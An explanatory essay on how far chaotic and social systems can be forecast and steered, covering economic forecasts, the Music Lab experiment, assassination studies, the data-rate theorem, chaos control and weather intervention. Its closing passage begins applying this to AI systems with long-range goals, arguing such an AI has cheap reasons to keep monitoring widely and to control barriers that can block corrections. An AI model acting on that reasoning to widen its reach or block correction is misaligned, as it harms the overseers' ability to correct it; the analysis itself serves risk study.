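In *How far can we forecast?* (2021), Jörg Breitung and Malte Knüppel tested professional forecasts of growth, inflation and other economic figures, and found that they contained little information beyond two to four quarters ahead. Past that point, a forecaster would do about as well by quoting the long-run average, the equivalent of climatology in weather forecasting. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian showed in 2001 that standard models predicted the coming year's inflation no better than assuming it would match the previous year's.

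Such short horizons can arise without chaos. Suppose that half of any departure from normal growth carries over into the next quarter, and that new shocks supply the rest. Today's growth then accounts for 25% of the variance in growth one quarter ahead, 6% after two quarters, 1.6% after three and 0.4% after a year. The forecast becomes useless about as quickly as observed, even though any present difference shrinks by half each quarter.

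Meteorologists can separate the two explanations by running a trusted model twice from slightly different starting conditions, but economists have no model they trust as much. If they tried this with a New Keynesian model and an agent-based model, the differences could grow in one and fade in the other, and nobody could say which was right about the economy. So economists have not measured how long small differences take to double, and they have no evidence of a finite limit on prediction like the two weeks that meteorologists debate.

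Economies resemble the weather more in how influence spreads than in how it grows. Supply links make a firm's fortunes depend on more and more other firms, faster than winds connect distant places, but the influence usually weakens along the way. The only good reason to expect a small difference to grow is a nearby threshold, as in the restaurant example, and how often real economies are near one is unknown.

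Economies are also sensitive to small differences because they are affected by the weather. Tiny differences in today's air affect where a hurricane comes ashore three years from now, and therefore which factories it floods. Two economies that were identical today but had slightly different weather would differ after that storm, even if they were perfectly stable. A stable economy would later recover from most of the damage, though perhaps with different firms in business. No survey of today's firms, however detailed, would help forecast the flood.

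## Whether social and political outcomes turn on small details

A society's history, like the atmosphere's, happens only once, so nobody can change one detail and see what would have happened. Social scientists can partly make up for this by running several copies of a small artificial society side by side, or by looking for real events that could easily have gone the other way.

### Eight copies of one music market

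*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website, Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors in that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

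The choices of the people who saw no counts measure each song's quality, meaning its appeal to this audience. In all eight worlds, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than in this independent group. Which songs were popular also varied between worlds. Any two groups of teenagers will differ a little in taste, so the researchers randomly split the independent group in half a thousand times and measured how much the halves differed. The worlds differed from one another more than the halves did.

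Watts wrote in the New York Times in 2007 that the song "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th out of 48 in the independent group, but first in one of the worlds and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five.

The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. When the researchers instead listed them by number of downloads, which made popularity harder to ignore, the songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict.

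This is good evidence that copying can amplify accidents, but it's not quite a test of sensitive dependence. The eight worlds began in the same state but received different visitors, so the differences came from new shocks, and the download counts made them larger. A direct test would send the same people in the same order through two worlds that differed by a single download, which is impossible because people would remember the first visit.

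*Leading the Herd Astray* was a follow-up with 12,207 participants in which the researchers deliberately made a large change to the counts. They inverted the popularity ranking and let the market continue. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the market as a whole didn't stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered.

### An urn that remembers its first draws

In the *Pólya urn*, a simple model named after the mathematician George Pólya, an outcome can depend heavily on small accidents without chaos. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The balls are like downloads of two songs, where each new listener is more likely to choose the song with more downloads.

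The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle at any value. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. Two blacks are equally likely, and so is one of each. For any number of draws, every possible number of reds is equally likely, so a final share of 5% red is as likely as one of 50%.

Now suppose that draw number *k* had come out black instead of red. The urn contains *k* + 2 balls after that draw, and one of them has a different colour, so the share of red is lower by 1/(*k* + 2). To see what happens to this gap later, let *s* be the share of red among *N* balls. The next ball is red with probability *s*, so the expected share after the next draw is

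$$\frac{Ns + s}{N+1} = s.$$

On average, then, the gap neither grows nor shrinks, and its size depends only on when the difference arose.

| Draw that comes out differently | Expected change in the final share of red |
|---|---|
| 1st | 33 points |
| 10th | 8 points |
| 100th | 1 point |
| 1,000th | 0.1 points |

A disturbance to the weather can eventually change everything, whether it happens today or next year, but the urn is sensitive only during the first few dozen draws. Economists call the urn's pattern *path dependence*. The share of red draws also becomes easier to forecast as the draws accumulate. If half of the first hundred draws are red, a forecast of the share a thousand draws later is typically off by 4.7 percentage points, and a forecast of the share the urn eventually settles at is off by 4.9.

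Even the early draws matter less if people partly follow their own taste. If each listener copies the crowd with probability *p* and otherwise chooses independently, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^−(1−*p*), where *n* is the number of choices so far. When half of all choices are copies, the gap falls to a tenth of its size after a hundred times as many choices. An early accident has a permanent effect only if later choices depend on nothing but earlier ones. The gap may have shrunk in roughly this way for the best songs in the inverted market.

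### When the assassin misses

In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. Bad weather had prevented him from flying back to Berlin, so he had gone early to catch a train. If he had stayed, the bomb would probably have killed him.

Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, treat assassination attempts as a natural experiment. Attacks on leaders are more common in some political circumstances, such as wartime, but once someone has fired the gun, whether the leader dies is largely luck. Countries whose leaders died should therefore resemble countries whose leaders survived, and later differences between them are probably due to the death.

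Jones and Olken searched newspaper archives for attacks on national leaders from 1875 to 2004 and found 298, of which 59 killed the leader. Their main comparison uses the 251 attacks in which the assassin fired the weapon or set off the bomb. They allowed for the type of weapon, because about 30% of gun attacks killed the leader but only 7% of bombings did. Before the attacks, countries whose leader was killed were similar to those whose leader survived in seven of the eight characteristics they checked, including wars, democracy and the leader's age, but differed in population.

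| Situation before the attack | Effect of the leader's death, compared with survival |
|---|---|
| Autocracy | 13 points more likely to become a democracy within a year |
| Autocracy | share of later leaders who take office lawfully is 19 points higher |
| Democracy | no change in institutions |
| Peace | no effect on whether a war starts |
| Small conflict | 33 points more likely to intensify |
| War with over 1,000 battle deaths | 25 points less likely to continue |

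The results for conflicts already under way rest on few cases and are only borderline significant. The evidence for an effect on autocracies is much stronger. Ten years after the attack, countries whose autocrat had died were still 19 percentage points more likely to be democracies than those whose autocrat had survived. After twenty years, most of that difference had disappeared.

The path of a bullet can change a country's institutions for a decade or more. The effect is large because one person held so much power, and it seems to fade rather than grow. This kind of sensitivity comes from a few easily identified sources, like the dependence of national output on the largest firms.

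Finding no average effect is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. If some deaths started wars and others prevented about as many, the rate of new wars would be the same after successful and failed attacks, even though each of those deaths had a large effect. Lorenz made the same point about his butterfly, which could prevent a tornado as easily as cause one. Jones and Olken remark that, taken literally, their result suggests the First World War might have begun even if the attack on Archduke Franz Ferdinand had failed, but an average over many attacks can't settle what would have happened in that case.

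Their figures also separate counterfactual dependence from leverage. They estimated, more tentatively, how each result compares with having no attack at all. The death of an autocrat raises the chance of democracy by about 13 points, while a failed attempt lowers it by about one, perhaps because the survivor tightens control. About a quarter of serious attempts succeed, so the average effect of an attempt is

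$$0.25 \times 13 - 0.75 \times 1 = 2.5 \text{ points}.$$

Measured by lawful changes of leader, the gains and losses cancel almost exactly. An attempt makes the country's future less certain without moving it far in any chosen direction.

### Failed predictions

Experts predict social outcomes badly, and many people infer from this that societies are chaotic. Researchers often score such predictions by R², which is 0 for someone who always guesses the average and 1 for someone who is always exactly right. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average, even though 0.2 is a fifth of the way from 0 to 1.

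Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many people would repost a link on Twitter, using only information available before it spread. They had 852 million tweets from a single month. Their best model reached an R² of 0.48, and a model using only how often people had reposted that user before did almost as well. The content of the link was almost no help. Because extra data hardly improved the predictions, they suspect that much of the remaining error is due to chance.

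They then simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million accounts, where each user who reposts a post passes it to each follower with a fixed probability. If all posts were equally catchy, a forecaster who knew the first user and exactly how catchy each post was would reach an R² of about 0.93. If catchiness varied by just 15%, R² would fall to 0.60, probably because catchier posts have larger and more variable audiences. Small errors in judging catchiness would lower it further.

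However, these ceilings arise partly because Martin and colleagues used a random number to determine whether each follower reposts. In reality, that may depend on whether the follower happened to be looking at a phone, which Twitter's records don't show. The ceilings therefore apply to someone who knows the posts and the network but not what each user is doing at that moment.

Forecasts also improve a great deal once the process has begun. A film's total earnings can be predicted well from its opening weekend, and a post's total reposts from the first few. The mix of colours in a Pólya urn also becomes predictable after many draws.

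### Predicting the lives of children

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, the largest test of whether researchers can predict individual lives. The data covered 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables about each, from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers gave 160 teams the outcomes at age 15 for half the families and asked them to predict the rest. The best R² was about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes: eviction, a parent losing a job, a parent joining a training programme, and the child's perseverance.

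A simple formula with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were far closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed, and reported the results in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). Some children's lives had changed after the last survey. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella eventually dropped out of school. The survey had also failed to record some earlier events, such as an elderly neighbour getting a girl ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble.

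A boy given the pseudonym Charles studied at home through an online school. In the term for which his grades were predicted, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grade average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother then stopped him from working there, and his grades recovered. A small cause had made the prediction wrong, but its effect faded within a year, whereas under sensitive dependence it would have grown.

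The models were also trained on too little data. Even if each of the 12,942 variables were a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, and the teams had training data on only about 2,100 children. Measuring more about each child would leave out fewer influences but make this problem worse.

### Why poor predictions are weak evidence

Suppose that a child's grades are the sum of five independent, equally important influences, and that researchers can measure only one. Their best possible R² is 0.2, about what the Fragile Families Challenge achieved. A slight change in any influence changes the grades only slightly, so this example involves no amplification of small differences. The same R² can also result from new shocks, as in economic forecasts, or from sensitive dependence.

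In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue that nobody can know how much prediction error will always remain. The error that statisticians call "irreducible" is only the part that no model can remove with the data available. A new measurement may remove some of it, as genetic data might for some life outcomes. Yan and Rahal suggest adding and improving information step by step to see how quickly each kind of error shrinks.

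The same approach could help detect sensitive dependence. If a forecast fails because a variable is missing, measuring that variable should improve the forecast at once, at every horizon the variable affects. If small differences grow exponentially, each tenfold gain in precision should extend the forecast by the same amount of time. Meteorologists have looked for that pattern with their models, but nobody has done so convincingly for a society.

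### Forecasts of world politics up to 25 years ahead

Most old long-range forecasts are no help here because, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has noted, they are often too vague to score. An exception is a set that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. The last of these forecasts could not be scored until 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

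The forecasters estimated the probability that various countries would openly become nuclear powers, and that various borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a fair chance of being right. They scored each answer by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The table gives approximate scores for the nuclear questions. The last two columns come from a straight line the researchers fitted to the scores.

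| Years ahead | Cases in which the country's status changed | Score from quoting that share every time | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Nobody could have known the shares in the second column beforehand, so doing better than the third column takes skill. The specialists did so comfortably even at 25 years. On borders, the error grew two and a half times as fast, reaching about 0.155 at 25 years, and specialists did no better than other forecasters. Forecasting the true share of borders that changed would have given an error of about 0.17.

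Fading knowledge doesn't explain all of the growth in error. More countries change status in 25 years than in five, so even someone who always answered "no change" would score worse at the longer horizon. The straight line can't show whether errors grow exponentially, because using it assumes that they don't. The samples were also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Still, Tetlock and colleagues have evidence that not all political forecasting is hopeless beyond a few years.

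### Is history chaotic?

Philosophers and historians took up this question in the early 1990s, mostly in the journal *History and Theory*. The philosopher Carl Hempel had argued in 1942 that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and earlier conditions. George Reisch replied in 1991 that if history is chaotic, such explanations can't cover long periods, even if the laws exist, because a historian would need to know the earlier conditions with impossible precision. The historian has to proceed in short steps and bring in new facts at each one, roughly as a narrative does.

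In the same year the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey argued that chaos is a problem for narratives too. A kingdom may be lost for want of a horseshoe nail, but if the lack of any one of a million nails could have lost it, a historian has little reason to build the story around one.

Paul Roth and Thomas Ryckman argued in 1995 that the analogy between history and chaos theory does not hold. Chaos is a property of particular equations, and nobody has equations that describe the French Revolution. Without them, calling history chaotic may only restate what historians already knew, that small causes sometimes have large effects.

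Reisch's conclusion doesn't depend on measuring a Lyapunov exponent for history, which critics are right to say nobody has done, because new shocks alone would force historians to bring in new facts as their accounts move forward in time.

Michael Shermer, a historian of science, proposed a pattern closer to the Pólya urn. In his model, accidents matter most early in a historical sequence, and later events become harder to divert as habits and institutions build up around the first choices. His standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout could easily have been different in the 1870s but had little chance of being replaced once millions of people had learned it. Shermer allows for later turning points at which small events matter again. This makes the model more realistic but harder to test, because historians can usually decide afterwards where a sequence began and which moments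 were turning points, whereas anyone can count the draws from an urn.

### Which people come into existence

Which people will exist depends heavily on tiny details. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit observed that if your parents had conceived a child a month later, that child would have grown from a different egg and sperm and would not have been you. He asked how many people could truly say that they would exist if nobody had invented railways and cars.

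Far smaller changes are enough to alter who is born. A typical conception involves more than a hundred million sperm cells, each with a different selection of the father's genes. A delay of a second will almost certainly let a different one reach the egg first, so Poincaré's remark about Napoleon applies to everyone.

The weather would spread such changes around the world. A tiny disturbance in the air today will probably have altered the weather almost everywhere within a few months. Rain or a hot night changes when people come home or go to bed, and whether they meet at all. From then on, nearly every child conceived would be a different child. About 130 million babies are born each year, so after some 35 years roughly half the people alive would be people who would not otherwise have existed, and after 120 years practically everyone would be.

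Yet the number of births would hardly change, and about 51% of the babies would still be boys. If chance decides the sex of each of 130 million babies, the share of boys typically varies by only 0.004 percentage points. The new children would also learn much the same languages, religions and laws as the others would have, because they would learn them from people who are already there.

Institutions could still change once the new people came to power, which would take about half a century, since national leaders are often in their fifties or sixties. The assassination results suggest that a change of ruler might matter more in autocracies, though they include the effect of the violent death itself. When Jones and Olken looked at autocrats who died naturally or by accident, they found much smaller changes in institutions, and only in the most extreme autocracies.

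Scientific discoveries may depend less on who is alive. Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection, so losing one of them would probably have delayed the discovery by years rather than centuries. But these cases are famous because two people succeeded, and if a discovery needed one particular person who was never born, nobody would know it was missing.

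## Steering a system that cannot be predicted far ahead

No one can predict the path of a pinball for more than a few pins. A good player can't see any further ahead, but can use the flippers to keep the ball in play for several minutes by judging where it will come down next, hitting it, and then judging again.

Suppose again that errors in a temperature double every day, so the temperature cannot be forecast a year ahead. Someone who could measure it and adjust it to within half a degree of a target every three days could keep it within four degrees (0.5 × 2³) of that target indefinitely.

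The prediction has to cover the time between the measurement and the correction taking effect, which can be long. Central banks meet every few weeks, but a change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its full effect on prices. The banks need to predict inflation about a year ahead, which standard models do poorly.

### How much information steering takes

Control theorists have worked out how little information a controller needs. This is useful for systems such as underwater vehicles, which can exchange data only slowly (Kawan 2020, *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*).

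Take a single quantity *x*, the deviation from a target, which doubles at every step unless a controller adds a push *u*:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t.$$

Suppose *x* starts somewhere between −1 and 1. After doubling, it lies between −2 and 2. A sensor now sends the controller one bit, which tells it whether the doubled value is positive or negative. The controller subtracts 1 if it is positive and adds 1 if it is negative, and the result is again between −1 and 1. Starting from 0.3, this gives:

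| Step | Value without control | Doubled value with control | Push | Value after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.8 | +1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 4.8 | −1.2 | +1 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 9.6 | −0.4 | +1 | 0.6 |

After 20 steps the value without control is over 300,000, while the controlled value is still between −1 and 1.

Each step doubles the range of possible values. A message of *R* bits lets the controller distinguish at most 2^*R* cases, so it divides that range by 2^*R* at best. The range therefore stays bounded only if the controller receives at least one bit per step. The controller can use any additional bits to correct for new disturbances. With two bits per step and disturbances of size up to *d*, it can keep the deviation within 2*d* indefinitely.

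The *data-rate theorem* generalises this to linear systems with many variables. Such a system has directions in which deviations multiply by a fixed factor *a*ᵢ at each step, called an eigenvalue. The controller can stabilise the system only if it receives information at a rate

$$R > \sum_{|a_i|>1} \log_2 |a_i|.$$

If the factors are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the required rate is 1 + 0.58, or about 1.6 bits per step. The third direction needs no information because deviations along it shrink on their own. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), several researchers found the formula for systems without noise, and Tatikonda and Mitter proved more general versions. In *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (2005), Nair and Evans extended it to systems with random disturbances.

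The formula does not include the horizon. Over a thousand steps, the controller in the example receives a thousand bits, about as many as a forecaster would need to predict the uncontrolled value that far ahead. But the forecaster must get them all at the start, from a measurement accurate to one part in 10³⁰¹. The controller gets each bit after the doubling has made it easy to read, like someone reading only the first digit at each step of the doubling map. It can also respond to later disturbances that no measurement of the present could reveal.

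In nonlinear systems, the information rate needed for control also depends on how specific the goal is. A chaotic system normally stays within a certain set of states, its *attractor*, without control. Kawan proves that keeping it there can require no information, even though small differences grow, while holding it to a single repeating path requires a rate equal to the sum of the growth rates. For goals between these extremes, the required rate is at least the total instability minus the part that only moves the system around inside the permitted set. By analogy, next July's weather needs no intervention to stay within the normal range for July, but making a particular day dry would take constant intervention.

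Frequent correction also shrinks the region a controller has to observe. In the chain of magnets, correcting one spin every ten time units requires watching only the nearest 16 or so spins on each side, while forecasting that spin 1,000 time units ahead would require data on 1,640 on each side. Even within the smaller region, the controller may not need every detail. *Finite determining parameters feedback control for distributed nonlinear dissipative systems* (2015) reports that, for some systems with friction, coarse measurements of a few variables are enough to reconstruct the full state.

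### Small pushes with large effects

*The Control of Dynamical Systems* attributes a motto to von Neumann: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." The reasoning for the second half is that a small push to an unstable system grows into a large change, so small pushes should be enough to control it.

But the controller's uncertainty about the state grows as fast as the effect of the push. If the push has size ε and the measurement error is δ, both grow by a factor of e^(λ*t*) in time *t*. The push can therefore determine the outcome only if ε is larger than δ. The gambler in Poincaré's game can't use the door to control the outcome because its effect is smaller than his error in measuring the state.

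In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published what is now called the OGY method, a systematic way to steer a chaotic system with small pushes. Such a system typically passes close to infinitely many *unstable periodic orbits*, paths it would repeat for ever if it were exactly on them. The method is to choose one of these orbits, wait until the system comes near it, and then slightly adjust a parameter, such as a voltage, each time the system starts to drift away.

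Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, demonstrate this with a simple chaotic rule:

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1-x_n), \qquad r = 3.7825.$$

This rule maps 0.7356 to itself, but a small deviation from that value changes sign and grows by a factor of 1.78 at each step. Whenever *x* is between 0.725 and 0.745, the controller adds seven times the deviation to *r*, so the deviation shrinks to 0.42 of its size at each step. These adjustments never change *r* by more than about 2%. Touchette and Lloyd switched the control on at step 50 and off at step 150, after which *x* immediately began to wander again.

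*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) reports that the method has worked on laboratory systems including a laser, a vibrating magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit and a chemical reaction. If these systems had settled into one stable rhythm, equally small adjustments would have changed that rhythm only slightly. However, the controller can choose only among orbits the system already has, and the smaller the permitted adjustments, the longer it must wait for the system to come close enough to the chosen orbit.

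The spacecraft ISEE-3 is the best-known example outside the laboratory. From 1978 it circled a point about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, in the direction of the Sun, where a spacecraft needs only small corrections to stay but drifts away without them. NASA later decided to send it to Comet Giacobini-Zinner, and controllers fired its thrusters to leave on 10 June 1982. The route took 37 firings and five passes by the Moon, as LePage recounts in *The ICE mission*. On the last pass, in December 1983, the spacecraft flew 120 kilometres above the lunar surface, and the Moon's gravity sent it towards the comet, which it reached in September 1985.

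daviddarling.info's *ICE (International Cometary Explorer)* calls it the first spacecraft steered by chaotic control and says that it had very little fuel left. The fuel part is wrong. Brandt, in *The International Cometary Explorer (ICE) Mission to Comets Giacobini-Zinner and Halley*, explains that it carried 94 kilograms at launch in case the rocket put it on the wrong course. The launch went well, so much of this was still in the tanks.

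The mission team also planned for correction. Astronomers photographed the comet 17 months before the encounter to check its position, because an unexpected position would have meant rescheduling the remaining thruster firings. The comet was within 4 arcseconds of where they expected it. Spaceflight suits this kind of steering because a trajectory involves few variables, engineers know the laws of motion, and they can measure positions very precisely.

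### Attempts to steer the weather

In September 1961 an aircraft carried eight canisters of silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther, and a second aircraft then measured weaker winds. The American government followed up with Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1981 but never established that seeding weakens hurricanes. A storm that weakens after seeding might have weakened anyway, as Lorenz's reply to White would suggest.

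Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can run the same storm with and without a push. But many early studies made the task too easy by giving the controller a perfect forecast of the storm. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairer test, which Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun introduced in 2022. One simulation stands in for nature. The controller receives only imperfect observations of that simulation, uses them to make an ensemble forecast, and then adds small pushes to the simulation.

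The trajectory of Lorenz's three-variable model from 1963 traces two wings, like a butterfly's, and switches between them at irregular intervals. Miyoshi and Sun tried to keep it in one wing. When some forecasts in their ensemble switched wings and others did not, the difference between one that stayed and one that switched indicated which way to push the system. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) repeated the experiment and had to widen the ensemble artificially, because the method needs forecasts of both kinds.

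Sawada and colleagues then applied a refined version to a simulated tropical cyclone, on a grid with points 5 kilometres apart. Every hour for three days, the controller made a one-hour forecast with 100 members and calculated where removing water vapour from the lowest layer of air would weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 hPa towards 960. They tried six versions of the controller, from one that dried nearly all the low-level air around the centre to one that dried only a few spots. All of them weakened the storm except the one that dried the fewest spots.

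The best places to act were about 250 kilometres from the centre, upstream of the strongest thunderclouds. The area acted on at any one time could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with around 100,000 required in an earlier study of cooling the sea. The change within the smaller area was large, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%.

This is encouraging for control with short forecasts, but the test conditions were favourable. The controller used the same model that produced the storm. It also received hourly readings of wind, temperature and humidity at every second grid point, with wind errors of only 0.1 metres per second, over a square 2,000 kilometres on each side. It therefore needed observations from an area thousands of times larger than the one it changed. Sawada and colleagues tested one storm and leave the success rate to later work.

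Japan has a research programme that aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050. Some researchers now calculate interventions with machine-learned weather models, as in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), because physics-based models are too slow for large numbers of trials. But Selz and Craig found that machine-learned models don't reproduce the fast growth of small differences, so an intervention that works in the model might have a different effect in the atmosphere. Physics-based simulations can also fail. In *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025), interventions as strong as those in an idealised test sometimes made a simulation of real atmospheric conditions break down.

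*Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", which would divert dangerous weather with small, well-timed pushes. So far only a toy model supports the idea, and finding the best time and place for a push in a full model of the atmosphere would take too much computation. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that even someone who could control the weather would have to adjust their inputs daily to keep up with the growing uncertainty.

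### When corrections fail

The doubling example shows how easily control can fail. Suppose the controller can push by at most 1 and misses the step after the last one in the table. The value goes from 0.6 to 1.2. It then grows to 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6 despite full pushes in the right direction, and it never comes back. Control can also fail when the controller's model is wrong. If deviations triple at each step but the controller expects them to double, a value of 0.9 becomes 1.7 after a full push and then 4.1.

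The push must also act on the directions in which deviations grow. Even with perfect forecasts, a harbour master can only move the ships, because he has no way to influence the storm. In an economy, the more basic problem is that there is no trusted model.

Controlling one part of a larger system poses a further difficulty because disturbances keep coming in from the rest. Sawada (2026) studied this in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, using equations that produce chaotic ripples on a surface. The controller was meant to make the ripples follow a chosen course. It succeeded when it acted strongly enough across the whole surface. When it acted with the same strength in only one square, 1/256 of the total area, it reduced the error briefly before errors from outside the square took over.

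Sawada estimates how long control lasts, meaning how long the error inside the square stays below its starting size:

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{(\gamma+\lambda)\,e_{\text{in}}}{b\,e_{\text{out}}}.$$

Here λ is the natural growth rate of errors, γ is how fast the controller suppresses them, and *b* is how strongly conditions outside the square affect those inside it. The initial gaps between the actual and desired states are *e*_in inside the square and *e*_out outside it. Cutting *b* to a tenth extends control by only 2.3 Lyapunov times, the same gain a forecast gets from a tenfold improvement in measurement. In 100 pairs of simulations, control generally lasted longer when the desired course differed from the natural one mainly inside the square. A dry afternoon in one city is therefore a more realistic goal if the weather elsewhere can stay as it would have been.

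In a chaotic system, errors outside the controlled region stop growing at some maximum size *E*, but the formula assumes they keep growing exponentially. With this limit and Sawada's other assumptions, the error inside settles at no more than about *bE*/γ, so a strong enough controller could keep the region under control indefinitely. Sawada's square was also only about as wide as one ripple, so all of it was close to the edge. In a wider region, incoming errors might die out before they reached the middle.

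Whether a more distant goal requires control over more of the world depends on whether the agent can keep making corrections. An agent that can act only once has to set right everything that could affect the outcome before the horizon, and the region that includes grows as the horizon gets further away. If the agent can keep correcting, its corrections must be strong enough, and it may need a margin around the outcome, but neither the strength nor the margin has to grow with the horizon.

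### Keeping disturbances out

A house with a thermostat illustrates the alternative to stronger correction. Suppose the heating responds in proportion to how far the house is from its target temperature, at a rate γ, and that heat leaks through the walls at a rate *b*. If the outdoor temperature is *E* degrees from the target, the house settles at

$$\frac{b}{b+\gamma}\,E$$

degrees from it. With *b* = 0.1 and γ = 1.4 per hour, a night that is 15 degrees too cold leaves the house 1 degree too cold. Doubling the strength of the heating reduces this to about half a degree, and so does halving the leak with better insulation.

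A change in the air over other continents today would change next month's outdoor temperature, but a thermostat needs only one indoor thermometer. This is enough because every influence on the room, wherever it began, affects that thermometer's reading before it does any harm. So an agent doesn't generally have reason to observe everything its outcome depends on. It may be enough to observe the outcome itself, if there is time to correct it.

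Touchette and Lloyd give a precise rule for trading measurement against actions that need none. They call an action *open-loop* if the controller takes it regardless of the system's state, like applying a hand brake. Measuring the uncertainty about the state in bits, they prove that

$$\text{uncertainty removed} \;\le\; \text{most that open-loop action can remove} + \text{bits measured}.$$

Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of eight cups, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. If the controller can only move the ball a fixed number of cups along, it has to learn all 3 bits to put the ball in a chosen cup. But if the table slopes so that balls from the first four cups roll into one cup and balls from the other four roll into another, the controller only has to learn one bit. The slope removes the other 2 bits of uncertainty without anyone observing the ball. Walls, locks and stores of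 food also reduce how much a controller has to learn.

Resetting a system to a saved state also needs no measurement. *Control of spatiotemporal chaos by stochastic resetting* (Aron and Kulkarni, 2026) studies chaotic systems that return to their starting state with probability *r* at each step. If differences double at each step without resets, resetting changes the average difference by a factor of 2(1 − *r*) per step, so it stops growing once *r* reaches one half. In a ring of 701 linked chaotic units, a reset probability of about 0.38 was enough to stop the growth, and at that point disturbances also stopped spreading along the ring. Restoring a computer from a backup works in much the same way, but loses whatever happened since the last copy. Another option is to stay out of the unstable region. AI Impacts notes that a pinball player can try to keep the ball away from the most chaotic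 parts of the board.

### Whether to watch or to insulate

The bakery with five suppliers at each tier has 155 firms in the first three tiers. The baker would have to monitor all of them to have warning of every interruption to the flour supply, and would still need to find another supplier in time. A month's stock of flour covers any interruption shorter than a month, whichever firm caused it. Insulation tends to be cheaper than monitoring when many possible disturbances arrive by the same few routes, because one barrier then stops them all, including those nobody thought of.

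A longer horizon also favours insulation if the barrier lasts. Within two years, a £50,000 vault is cheaper than a guard paid £30,000 a year. Stocks need to grow with the horizon only if they can't be refilled. A baker who can restock needs only enough flour for the longest likely interruption in supply, however many years the bakery will run, but one who could never buy flour again would need thirty times as much for thirty years as for one.

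Monitoring takes less effort than shielding something from disturbances when the disturbances are rare, develop slowly and come from a few known places. It is also the only choice for many goals that involve the rest of the world. A baker who wants the largest chain in the country can't shield its market share from outside influence, because the share depends on what customers and competitors do. Fresh milk is hard to stockpile, and a business plan that nobody may change will be out of date in a few years.

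Monitoring and insulation can both keep the causal footprint of a goal small. Monitoring gives an agent reason to gather information over a wide area and perhaps to act wherever trouble begins. Insulation removes most of the need for information, but the agent has to control the barrier and whatever is inside it. The barrier can also harm other people. If every baker stocks up during a shortage, there is less flour for everyone else. Insulation can also block corrections, as when a vault that protects a will from thieves keeps out the solicitor who needs to fix a mistake in it.

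## What follows for AI systems that pursue long-range goals

A baker stops checking on suppliers when the checking costs more than the interruptions it would prevent. An AI system could read thousands of company reports for the price of a few phone calls, so it would have reason to go on checking for much longer. This gives the argument from long horizons its strongest form. Suppose that success is worth *V* to an agent, and that observing or changing some detail raises the chance of success by Δ*p* at a cost of *c*. The detail is worth the trouble if

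$$V\,\Delta p > c.$$

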